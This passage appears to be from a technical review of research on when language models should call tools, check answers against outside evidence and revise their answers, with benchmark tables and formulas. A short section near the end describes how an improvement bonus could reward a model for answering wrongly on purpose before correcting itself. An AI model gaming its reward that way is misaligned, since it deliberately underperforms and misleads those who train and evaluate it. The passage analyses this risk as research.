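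TriviaQA was the only dataset where the simple trigger clearly did better than always searching. It answered 20 more questions correctly and skipped 78% of the searches. On Natural Questions, it answered five more correctly and skipped 27%. On the other four datasets, it searched for nearly every question, so it was almost the same as always searching.

This isn't necessarily a fault in the trigger, because even a good trigger can avoid few searches when the model is usually wrong. Llama answered only about 11% of the MuSiQue questions correctly by itself, so a perfect detector of wrong answers would still search for about 89% of them.

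Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that uncertainty measures consistently beat constant retrieval in both accuracy and efficiency. Their results don't fully support this. Always searching takes one search and one call to the model. The trigger needs an initial answer before it can measure doubt, then a second model call whenever it searches. If it searches for a share q of the questions, it saves 1 − q searches per question but adds q model calls. It is therefore cheaper only if:

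cost of a search / cost of a model call > q / (1 − q)

A search has to cost at least 0.28 times as much as a model call on TriviaQA, 2.7 times as much on Natural Questions, and 99 times as much on HotpotQA. These ratios are calculated as if all model calls cost the same, although a call costs more when the prompt includes retrieved documents.

The published call counts also seem to understate how many model calls are needed by measures based on disagreement among samples. The count for these measures is one plus the number of searches, which doesn't include the extra samples they need. Entropy doesn't need extra samples, so its count is more reliable.

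The elaborate methods did better on questions that need several facts. DRAGIN scored eight points higher than the simple trigger on 2WikiMultihopQA. The gain probably came from searching about three times with better queries. It can't have come from knowing when to search, because DRAGIN's signal had an AUROC of only 0.46 for detecting which questions the model would get wrong. IRCoT, which also searches repeatedly, scored 45.4% on the same dataset. The simple trigger allowed only one search per question, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of when to search from the effect of how much.

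In this test, FLARE scored 37.2% on HotpotQA and 23.8% on SQuAD, both below always searching, although it searched more than twice per question.

The researchers also trained each simple trigger on one dataset and tested it on another. Accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the triggers tended to search more often. A trigger may therefore keep most of its accuracy on new questions but lose the benefit of searching less often.

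### Do models call tools when calls help?

Many current models can decide when to call a tool. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make these calls at the right times. Seven models completed each task without the tool, with a required call, and when free to choose whether to call it. The tools were web search and a calculator, with three tasks for each.

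In one search task, the models described 500 people, places and other entities that users had mentioned in real chats. Another model scored each description's factual accuracy from 0 to 1. The last column shows the score from always taking the better of the two descriptions in hindsight. The figures in brackets show the share of questions with a tool call.

| Model | Never call | Always call | Model decides | Best in hindsight |
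|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

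Letting models decide when to call the tool reduced the number of calls, but no model scored higher than it did when it always called the tool. Some models still chose better than chance. GPT-OSS averaged 0.72, whereas searching for a random 30% of the entities would have given it about 0.66. GPT-5.5, however, searched for 32% of the entities and scored no higher than it did without searching.

The hindsight column overstates what a better trigger could achieve. GPT-5.5 ran at a temperature of 1, so two descriptions of the same entity could differ by chance, and picking the better one counts some of that chance difference as a gain.

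For GPT-OSS, Wu and colleagues also sorted the scores into low, middle and high bands. Searching moved 154 descriptions to a higher band and 56 to a lower one, and left 290 in the same band. Of the 150 already in the high band, 48 dropped out of it, losses that a perfect trigger would have avoided.

A model that needs help may not benefit from a tool. On GSM-Hard, a set of math problems with large numbers, Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator for 97% of the problems and solved only 2%. When the researchers accepted its calls on only 20% of the problems, it solved 14%. The small model needed help with arithmetic, but it often failed to use the calculator properly.

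### Reading the need for a tool from activations

Wu and colleagues then trained a small classifier on each open model's activations to predict whether the model would do badly without a tool. With searches limited to 40% of the entities, choosing those entities with the classifier raised Gemma's score from 0.67 to 0.71 and Llama's from 0.64 to 0.67. The baseline was easy to beat because it accepted the model's own tool calls in order until it reached the limit.

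Using a classifier to predict when a model needs a tool can also make results worse. On GSM-Hard, Mistral scored 0.51 when it decided for itself whether to use the calculator, which it did on 5% of the problems. When the classifier decided, Mistral used the calculator on 43% of the problems and scored 0.43. Classifiers trained to predict whether a call would help brought only small and inconsistent gains. The benefit of a call depends on what the tool returns and how the model uses it, and the model's activations before the call contain little information about either.

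*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger results on its own benchmark for deciding whether to call a tool. The benchmark has 2,250 single-step test tasks in arithmetic, factual knowledge and step-by-step procedures such as tracing code. Most models can do the easy tasks, such as naming the capital of France, unaided. Many of the hard tasks, such as looking up an invented event, are practically impossible without a tool.

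Models called tools far more often than they needed to. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced calls on both easy and hard tasks. Across six models, this prompt reduced calls by 0.46 per task and accuracy by 8.4 points.

The researchers instead trained a probe on 900 tasks, labelled by whether the model failed without tools. The probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt, so it doesn't need an initial answer. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96. Depending on the probe's prediction, the system starts the reply with a sentence saying either that the model can solve the task directly or that it needs a tool, and the model continues from there.

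On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, they compared the probe with other signals that controlled the same opening sentence:

| Signal | Accuracy | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model decides) | 89.2% | 0.941 |
| Asking the model whether it can manage without tools | 87.1% | 0.757 |
| Probability that the reply starts with a tool call | 85.6% | 0.760 |
| Probe | 90.4% | 0.759 |
| Probe with a threshold that allows fewer calls | 88.5% | 0.582 |

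With about the same number of calls, using the probe was 3.3 points more accurate than asking the model. Compared with letting the model decide, the probe got about 27 more tasks right with about 410 fewer calls. With the stricter threshold, it avoided 38% of the calls, but accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

Over all six models, the stricter setting saved 0.48 calls per task and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on average. The change in accuracy varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 69.7%, while Llama-3.3-70B rose from 83.1% to about 88%. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 69% even with a threshold that allowed many more calls, so the inserted sentence itself probably disrupted its tool use.

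The benchmark may also make it unusually easy to predict whether a tool is needed, because it contrasts trivial tasks with impossible ones. The probe still had an AUROC of at least 0.83 within each difficulty level, so it didn't just separate easy tasks from hard ones. But it could have learned which types of task a model tends to fail. On six ordinary question-answering datasets, the same kind of probe had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.80 without retraining.

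The reduction in searches on those datasets also depends on the baseline. On 250 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen3-4B made 670 searches by default and 297 with the probe, a reduction of 56%. But a prompt that made tool use compulsory cut them to 312. Most of the reduction therefore came from stopping repeated searches, not from identifying questions that needed none. The probe was more accurate, at 39.2% against 36.0%, but the difference is eight questions, and the researchers picked the best of five thresholds for each dataset.

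### Rewarding doubt about wrong decisions

A developer can also train the model to make better decisions about tools. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zhou, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking to choose whether to answer directly, call a tool, ask the user for missing information or say that it can't help.

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded correct choices but also made the model more confident in its wrong ones. The researchers measured confidence by perplexity, which is 1 when the model is certain of every token and rises as it becomes less certain. Training increased the overlap between the perplexities of right and wrong decisions from 34.5% to 70.2%, which would make it much harder to separate right decisions from wrong ones with a trigger.

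Their method, TRUST, multiplies the part of the reward for choosing the right action by a coefficient:

c = σ((mean perplexity of wrong decisions − mean perplexity of right ones) / 0.1)

σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. If wrong decisions have a mean perplexity of 1.5 and right ones 1.2, c is about 0.95, but it falls to about 0.05 if the values are swapped. The model therefore receives a higher reward when it is less certain of its wrong decisions than of its right ones.

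The table shows results on When2Call, a benchmark for these four choices. All figures are percentages.

| Version of the model | Right decisions | Unsupported tool calls | Answered directly when it shouldn't have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.4 | 41.5 | 17.1 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 72.5 | 5.7 | 24.8 |
| TRUST | 80.8 | 17.8 | 5.1 |

Ordinary training nearly eliminated unsupported calls, but the model then answered directly too often. TRUST balanced these two errors better. It brought the overlap between right and wrong decisions back to 35.3%, about the same as before training, so it preserved the model's original separation between them but did not improve it. A training-free method that used the model's stated confidence to control its behaviour scored only 56.4%.

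On BFCL-V4, a broader test of tool use, TRUST raised the overall score from 38.6 to 48.0, while ordinary training barely changed it. But TRUST's scores for web search and multi-turn conversations were slightly lower than before training. These benchmarks mostly measure whether the model makes the expected decision or call, so they don't show whether TRUST leads to more accurate final answers than always or never calling a tool.

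### Why one threshold isn't enough

An agent has to judge whether it needs a tool and, after using one, whether it can trust its answer. These judgments need separate thresholds because they predict different things and their errors have different consequences. A false alarm before the call wastes a search, while one afterwards may lead the agent to withhold a correct answer or take up a person's time.

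Confidence values from before and after a search are also not directly comparable. Suppose a model is asked when a village church was built and gives its best guess a probability of 0.3. It searches, finds a page about another village with the same name, and copies the date from that page with a probability of 0.97. The first value correctly indicated that the model needed help, but the second mostly reflects how clearly the page states a date. A confidence threshold set on answers without tools would accept the wrong date.

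Han and colleagues used one threshold for both decisions to save money, and they acknowledge that it may not be the best choice after a tool call. The survey by Zhang and colleagues finds the same gap in most methods, which decide whether to call a tool but not how to handle errors in what it returns.

In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how information about uncertainty can be lost between an agent's steps. An agent may make a nearly even choice between two search queries, but the next component receives only the chosen query or the passage it retrieved, so the choice looks the same as a confident one. In their experiments, passing on a signal of the earlier uncertainty reduced overconfidence in every model they tested. They argue that a single confidence score leaves out too much information, since it doesn't indicate whether the problem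 lies in the query, the evidence or the choice of tool.

Good confidence values for individual steps don't solve the problem either. Suppose an agent takes two steps, each of which is right 80% of the time, and reports a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.8 for each. With these same confidence values, both steps are right 64% of the time if the errors are independent, 80% if they always happen together, and 60% if they never do.

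Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on real agent runs of up to 50 steps and found that the errors were linked. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs.

A developer can set both thresholds from one set of labelled questions by running the model on each question with and without the tool. The first threshold should depend on how much the tool changes accuracy at each level of initial confidence. The second should depend on how often the tool-assisted answers are right at each level of final confidence.

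## Does checking doubtful answers against outside evidence help?

After the model answers, a system can also use a tool to check the answer against something outside the model, such as unit tests, a reference database, retrieved text or a separate verifier. An outside check can catch errors even when the model's uncertainty is low. It can also raise the repair rate, depending on how much information it gives the model.

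| What the feedback tells the model | Example | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| That the answer is wrong | A verifier replies "incorrect" | Find the mistake and fix it |
| Where it is wrong | An error message names the line that crashed | Fix the mistake |
| What is right | A database returns the correct formula | Copy the value and redo whatever depends on it |

Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right answer to a yes/no question, but rules out only one possible answer to an open question. Retrieved text may contain the right answer, but the model has to identify it.

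### Checking with and without tools

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer a question, write search queries to check its answer, and read up to 400 characters from the top result. The model then critiqued and corrected the answer, for up to three rounds. For mathematics, it wrote a program and received the output or error message. The method checks every answer, so it has no threshold for doubt.

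The researchers also ran the method without the tools to measure what they added. In the search tasks, this meant the model had to write the evidence itself. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy in percent. AmbigNQ contains factual questions that can be ambiguous, SVAMP contains short arithmetic problems, and TabMWP contains problems about tables.

| Policy | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | GSM8K | SVAMP | TabMWP |
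|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial answer | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 72.5 | 82.0 | 75.0 |
| Check without the tool | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 87.0 |
| Check with the tool | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 | 78.2 | 83.3 | 89.0 |
| Majority vote over ten answers | 52.6 | 75.4 | 35.8 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Gou and colleagues conclude that outside feedback is crucial. The results on factual questions support this, since nearly all of the gain on HotpotQA and two thirds of the gain on AmbigNQ required the search engine. But on TriviaQA, a majority vote did just as well. In mathematics, most of the gain came without running the program, including 12 of the 14 points on TabMWP. A likely reason is that running a program shows whether it crashes, but not whether the number it prints is right.

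They also used the method to make text less toxic. With scores from an outside toxicity detector as feedback, the share of prompts that produced toxic text at least once in 25 attempts fell from 19.2% to 4.0%. Without that feedback, it rose to 22.3%. But the same detector graded the results, so the experiment couldn't measure toxic text that the detector misses.

### Checking chemistry claims against databases

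In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, the feedback contains the right value. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B answered 528 prompts about substances, covering properties such as molecular formula, crystal structure and formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements). The system then worked as follows:

1. A program searched the answer for checkable claims, such as a compound's name and its formula.
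2. It checked each claim by the cheapest method that could settle it, starting with the syntax of the formula and moving on to databases and tables of known properties.
3. It flagged a formula that didn't match the reference, or a formation energy that differed from it by more than a set tolerance.
4. It gave the model the reference value for each flagged claim and had it answer again. Answers without a flag stayed as they were.

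| Claim | Errors caught | Error rate before → after | Answers corrected | Answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 82% | 22% → 4% | 86 | 6 |
| Formation energy | 19% | 31% → 24% | 45 | 18 |

The error rates cover only answers in which the program could find a value. For crystal structures, the system corrected five wrong answers but made seven correct ones wrong.

The model repaired 80% to 97% of the errors the system flagged, depending on the type of claim, so the improvement was limited mainly by how many errors the system detected. For formation energy, the system missed 81% of errors, which would have remained even if the model had repaired every flagged one.

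The program missed errors largely because it couldn't parse the claims. It caught none of Qwen's 57 formation-energy errors, so Qwen's answers barely improved there despite an error rate of 59%. Claude Haiku 4.5, tested separately, wrote formulas with special subscript characters that the program couldn't parse. Half of its formulas were wrong, and the system corrected none of them.

The gains also depended on how many errors each model made initially. Qwen's error rate on formulas fell from 46% to 1% and DeepSeek's from 20% to 2%. Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 10% to 8% and GPT-5.5's from 1% to zero, but neither change was significant.

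#### Flagging without the right value

To catch more of the formation-energy errors, the researchers added a test of the model's uncertainty for claims that the database check didn't flag. The system compared eight sampled answers and flagged the claim if they disagreed. This raised the share of errors caught from 19% to about 94%, but the error rate stayed the same or rose.

One reason is that these flags didn't include a reference value, so the model could only guess again at a value it may never have learned. Only 46% of the flagged answers it regenerated became correct.

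The other reason is that the signal was a poor trigger. It flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's formation energies overall and 94% of the correct ones, so it did no better than flagging at random. The experiment doesn't show how much each problem contributed. A system could instead use disagreement to trigger a database lookup, and the researchers suggest combining detectors with reference values in future work.

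Asking the models to critique themselves without any tool didn't help either. On formation energy, self-critique corrected 35 answers but made 55 wrong, raising the error rate from 31% to 38%. Some of this increase may come from the program misreading a special minus sign that the models sometimes wrote. The researchers corrected for this when they tested CoVe, the method that uses checking questions. CoVe's error rate was 29.5%, compared with 31.3% for the initial answers.

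#### Is it better than looking everything up?

The researchers report that their system did better than giving the model the reference facts with every prompt. On formulas, 25% of the system's answers were wrong or unreadable, compared with 43% when the model always received the facts. But 65% of the unreadable answers in the second group contained the right formula in a form the program couldn't match to the compound.

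Another of their tests favours the fixed policy. They looked up every compound in PubChem, a public chemistry database, and put the result in the prompt. With this policy, 0.2% of the formulas were wrong and 4.8% of the answers were unreadable, a combined failure rate of about 5%. It took one model call per question, while the flagging system averaged 1.75. The flagging system made 3.2 times fewer retrievals on formulas, but this counts only the reference values it gave to the model, not the lookups it made to check claims. Checking required a database or table for about 59% of all claims.

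Looking everything up worked less well for substances that are hard to identify by name. The search found only 23% of the entries for formation energy, and the error rate didn't improve.

#### When the check itself is wrong

Checking against an outside reference can also make answers worse. On physical constants, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly at first, but their accuracy fell to 97% and 94% after the check. The entire drop came from correct answers that the check flagged as wrong, and correcting an outdated reference value eliminated it. For band gaps, an electronic property of materials, a simple check flagged 116 answers as wrong, but 107 of them matched experiments. The check used a database of calculated values, which tend to be too low.

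A check also has to cover the answer the user needs. In 52 tasks that used a chemical fact to reach a final answer, checking only the fact changed accuracy from 83% to 80%, which is within the margin of error. The system mostly flagged claims that didn't affect the answer, and regenerating answers made 8% of the right ones wrong. When the researchers also computed the final quantity from the verified fact and gave it to the model, accuracy rose to 90%.

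### Checking uncertain sentences as the model writes

*Once-More* (Gao, Ng and Wang, 2026) uses a verifier to check uncertain parts of an answer while the model is still writing it. The model writes one unit at a time, usually a sentence. The system measures each unit's perplexity and sends roughly the most uncertain quarter to the verifier.

If the verifier rejects a unit, the model rewrites it using the verifier's feedback. The system also lowers the probability of the tokens the model chose before, especially the uncertain ones, to keep the model from repeating the mistake. If the rewrite also fails, the system goes back to an earlier point and continues from there.

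Once-More's verifier is by default another copy of the same model, so the method is mostly intrinsic revision. With Qwen3-14B, it raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 36.7%, compared with 28.8% for both Self-Refine and CRITIC. The gain amounts to three problems out of 30, averaged over three runs. The comparison with CRITIC is also weak in mathematics, because Gao and colleagues gave CRITIC no outside evidence there. On GPQA, where CRITIC received search results, it scored 50.5% and Once-More scored 55.6%. With the 4-billion-parameter model, CRITIC was slightly ahead.

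Changing the verifier shows how much its ability matters. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Answering model | Verifier | AIME 2024 | LiveBench reasoning | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 13.3 | 20.3 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | 16.7 | 33.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 33.3 | 41.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 26.7 | 44.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 30.0 | 46.5 | 50.0 |
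| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B | 36.7 | 52.5 | 55.6 |

A stronger verifier made the small model much more accurate. Using the larger model both to answer and to verify was more accurate still, so pairing the two models makes sense only if it saves enough computation.

Both parts of the correction contributed. Without correction, the 14B model scored 26.7% on AIME. Feedback alone raised this to 33.3%, and changing the token probabilities alone raised it to 30.3%. Correction also worked better when the model's answer was checked in small units. Accuracy stayed between 34% and 37% with units of up to four sentences, but fell back to 26.7% with units of 64 sentences or more.

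The ablations don't test the trigger. Gao and colleagues didn't verify every sentence or choose sentences at random, so the gain may come from the verifier and the rewriting, not from the timing. There is also a problem with the published perplexity formula:

perplexity = exp(−(1/K) Σ ln qᵢ), summed over the K most likely tokens

With K = 5, the printed formula gives 5 when all five tokens have a probability of 0.2, and about 121 when one token has a probability of 0.99 and the other four have 0.0025 each. The result therefore rises with certainty, but the method needs it to fall. The program may use a different formula, since the paper's graphs show higher perplexity for wrong answers.

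### Sending only doubtful answers to a costly verifier

A good verifier may be a large model, a long test run or a person, all of which can be expensive, so a developer may want to use it only on doubtful answers. In the earlier example, 800 of 1,000 answers are right, and the trigger flags 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Suppose the verifier rejects 80% of the wrong answers it checks and 10% of the right ones, and revision repairs 60% of the rejected wrong answers and spoils 10% of the rejected right ones. Verifying everything gains 88 right answers. Verifying only the flagged answers gains about 66, but needs 300 checks instead of 1,000. With a good verifier, the trigger mainly saves money, and accuracy is usually somewhat lower than if every answer were verified.

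*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) tested this trade-off with two thresholds. The system gives each answer a score that takes little compute, such as agreement among samples. It rejects answers with low scores, accepts those with high scores and sends the rest to the strong verifier. It adjusts the thresholds as it goes to keep the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections near chosen targets. It must also send a few low- and high-scoring answers to the strong verifier at random, because it could not otherwise detect scoring errors among them.

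In one test, a model solved small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time, and a single wrong digit often made the puzzle unsolvable. The last column shows the expected accuracy of choosing at random, for each puzzle, between using the low-compute score alone and verifying everything, with the same average number of strong checks.

| Policy | Strong checks per puzzle | Accuracy | Random choice, calculated |
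|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap score only | 0 | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| Two thresholds, 10% error target | 1.24 | 39.0% | 36.1% |
| Two thresholds, 3% error target | 2.14 | 42.7% | 37.9% |
| Two thresholds, 1% error target | 2.87 | 43.1% | 39.3% |
| Verify everything | 5.32 | 44.2% | 44.2% |

The system used 46% fewer strong checks than verifying everything, and its accuracy was within 1.1 points. It also did better than a random choice. The saving was smaller on the hardest MATH problems, where the system reached 60% accuracy with two checks per problem, while verifying everything reached 63.5% with 2.8. Kiyani and colleagues assume the strong verifier is always right, so these results don't account for any mistakes it makes.

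#### When random selection works just as well

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares two real verifiers on 495 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Jev is a cheap model that returns a label and a probability without writing text. GPT-6 Astra is expensive, and a system combining the two uses it only for claims on which Jev has low confidence. Balanced accuracy gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight.

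| Policy | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev only | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra when Jev is unsure | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra only | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |

The combined system matched GPT-6 Astra at a third of the cost, but it did just as well when Do Rosario and Atef picked the same share of claims to send to GPT-6 Astra at random. The two verifiers were about equally accurate overall, so almost any mixture of them would score about the same. Jev's probabilities separated its errors from its correct verdicts only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.722.

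Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how many unsupported claims a system lets through, which matters to users. GPT-6 Astra let through fewer, and the combined system lost about half of that advantage.

#### Using disagreement to decide when to verify

*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) reports better results from a system that samples several answers and calls the verifier only if they differ. On three benchmarks, this was 3.5 to 5.9 points more accurate than a majority vote over four answers. Adding the fourth answer to the vote had raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.4 points, so adding more was unlikely to match the verifier's gain. On GSM8K, a check used 4,008 tokens and the average over all questions was 1,038, so about 26% of questions needed one. Skipping the other checks saves tokens but loses some accuracy, because the system never checks a wrong answer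 that all the samples share.

#### The same model as verifier

Selective checking can look more useful than it is if the first attempt is cut short. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) had Qwen3-4B check its own solutions, so they did not test outside evidence. A small classifier chose which solutions to check, using signs such as whether the model had run out of tokens. On MATH-500, checking 48% of the solutions raised accuracy from 59.0% to 76.3%, while checking all of them gave 75.5%. But many of the initial failures were unfinished solutions, and doubling the token limit on the first attempt gave 76.0% without any checking and used 28% fewer tokens.

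### What verifiers miss

In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured how often a verifier accepts wrong answers, which they call its blind-spot rate. They used mathematics problems with known answers but hid those answers from the verifier.

When GPT-4o mini checked GSM8K answers, the share of wrong answers it accepted (the blind-spot rate) rose from 12% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion. The stronger model's mistakes were probably more convincing. But a stronger model also makes fewer mistakes, so a higher blind-spot rate doesn't necessarily mean that more wrong answers reach users. For example, if a model is wrong 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 12% of its wrong answers, 7.2% of all its answers are accepted errors. With an error rate of 10% and a blind-spot rate of 55%, the share is 5.5%.

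Stronger verifiers missed far fewer wrong answers. On hard MATH problems answered by a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini accepted between 5% and 9%. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, although only 39% were wrong. Most of those rejections were correct, and the share of correct answers it rejected works out at about 15%. Rajput and colleagues argue that so many rejections cancel the savings of using a small model, but the main reason for the rejections is that the small model was wrong so often.

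While a 7B model was repeatedly fine-tuned on corrections, the verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, but the real error rate in the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%. These figures come from a single training run, but the gap is too large for chance variation to explain. A developer who uses the same verifier to accept answers and monitor quality can't see the errors it misses.

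The experiments above used real language models, but Rajput and colleagues also make a claim based on a mathematical model and a simulation, that training on the verifier's rejections can't remove the errors it accepts. In the simulation, the verifier accepted every answer in a fixed part of the input space, and a simple classifier learned only from the answers the verifier rejected. The delivered error rate fell from 33% to 25% and levelled off, whereas with a perfect verifier it reached zero. This shows that the argument is consistent, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in practice. Rajput and colleagues couldn't test the claim on language models because their fine-tuning made the models worse.

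### Why shared errors survive repeated checks

The same problem can appear without training when a system checks and revises an answer several times. The system never revises errors that the verifier always accepts, just as it never revises errors that a trigger misses in every round. If the verifier accepts the same 60 of 200 wrong answers every time, at least those 60 stay wrong, however many rounds the system runs.

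Trying again until the verifier accepts an answer has a similar limit. If the model is right 40% of the time on a question, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, then 36% of attempts are right and accepted and 12% are wrong and accepted. So a quarter of the accepted answers are wrong, no matter how many attempts the system allows.

When a system verifies only the answers that a doubt signal flags, it can miss errors because the signal didn't flag them or because the verifier didn't catch them. If the signal flags 70% of errors and the verifier catches 80% of those, the system catches only 56% of all errors.

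A second verifier helps if it makes different mistakes. In the simulation by Rajput and colleagues, four verifiers with independent blind spots cut the final error rate from 25% to 14%. Real verifiers share more of their mistakes. In the test by Do Rosario and Atef, Jev and GPT-6 Astra were both wrong on 66 claims, compared with about 22 if their errors had been independent. Both accepted 24 of the 198 unsupported claims, so requiring approval from both would have reduced the share of unsupported claims accepted to 12.1%, from 14.1% with GPT-6 Astra alone.

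## Can training make models revise better?

Outside checks only give a model new information, but training can change how it revises. It can teach the model to correct more wrong answers, keep more right ones or signal its doubt more accurately. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of a wrong answer followed by a right one, but models trained this way often learn something other than how to correct their mistakes.

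### Why a model may learn to leave its answers alone

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues tried fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH problems before developing their own method, SCoRe. The model answered each problem, received a prompt warning of a possible error, and answered again.

The training examples came from two methods. STaR used the model's own successful corrections, while Pair-SFT paired a wrong answer with a right one from a separate attempt at the same problem. A variant of each method added examples in which both answers were right.

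The table shows results on 500 test problems. The repair and damage rates are calculated from the published changes, which the paper gives as shares of all problems.

| Training | First answer | After revision | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
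| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

After STaR training only on examples of wrong answers being corrected, the model still changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones when revising. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right reduced these errors, but the model also corrected fewer wrong answers. With Pair-SFT, adding such examples eliminated both kinds of change.

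One cause Kumar and colleagues identify is that the examples contain errors from before training, while the model has to correct the errors it makes afterwards. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones.

The other cause is that a model can get a good second answer without revising. If it answers correctly the first time and repeats that answer, it does as well on the training problems as a model that corrects its mistakes. Reinforcement learning on the model's own fresh answers removes the first cause but not this one. When the researchers tried the ordinary form of it, the first and second answers both improved, but the gap between them didn't grow.

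### How SCoRe rewards improvement

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift from the original model's. Since the model can't easily improve its first answers, it has to revise better to increase its reward.

The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement:

bonus = α × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

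A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The multiplier α is positive and, according to the researchers, ideally above 1. The bonus becomes a penalty when the model changes a right answer to a wrong one.

On MATH, revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 after, which the paper reports as an improvement of 15.6 points. Of these, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. Revision gained 2.2 points when training omitted the first stage and 2.6 when it omitted the bonus.

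Some of SCoRe's final accuracy came from better first answers. A model trained with reinforcement learning to give a single answer reached 61.8% without revision, so SCoRe's revised answers were only 2.6 points better, or 13 problems out of 500. But with 32 solutions per problem, voting over 16 solutions and one revision of each raised accuracy by 10.5 points, compared with 7.4 for voting over 32 independent solutions.

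In programming, most of the benefit came from repairs. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and tested it on HumanEval. Training raised accuracy after revision from 56.7% to 64.6%, although first-answer accuracy fell slightly, from 53.7% to 52.4%. The repair rate rose from about 17% to 32%, and the damage rate fell from about 9% to 6%.

A trigger helps less when a model rarely makes its answers worse by revising them. On MATH, a perfect trigger would have scored 4.6 points higher than the better of always revising and never revising for the untrained model. After SCoRe training, it would score only 1.4 points higher than always revising.

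### Why a model may learn to err first

Training a model on wrong answers followed by corrections can also teach it to make the mistakes. If it learns to imitate the whole example, it learns to write the wrong answer as well as the right one.

A reward for improvement can have a similar effect. In SCoRe's second stage, two right answers earn 2 points in total, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α, or 3 points if α is 2. A model that could answer correctly at once would then earn more by answering incorrectly first. This assumes that training credits the first answer with the bonus, and it ignores the penalty for drifting from the original model. The MATH results show no sign of the problem, since first-answer accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

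*S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to alternate between solving a problem and checking the solution. The model's own verdict triggers revision, since it tries again whenever it judges a solution incorrect and ends the reply once it judges one correct. Each training example contains up to four attempts, with the model's own wrong attempts first and a right one last. Fine-tuning excludes the wrong attempts from the training error, so the model reads them as context but learns to write only the checks and the final solution.

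Reinforcement learning then rewards either the final answer alone or every attempt and verdict. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 in percent.

| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning | Then rewarded for final answer | Then rewarded for every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 49.6 | 55.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 51.2 | 61.2 | 64.8 | 65.4 |
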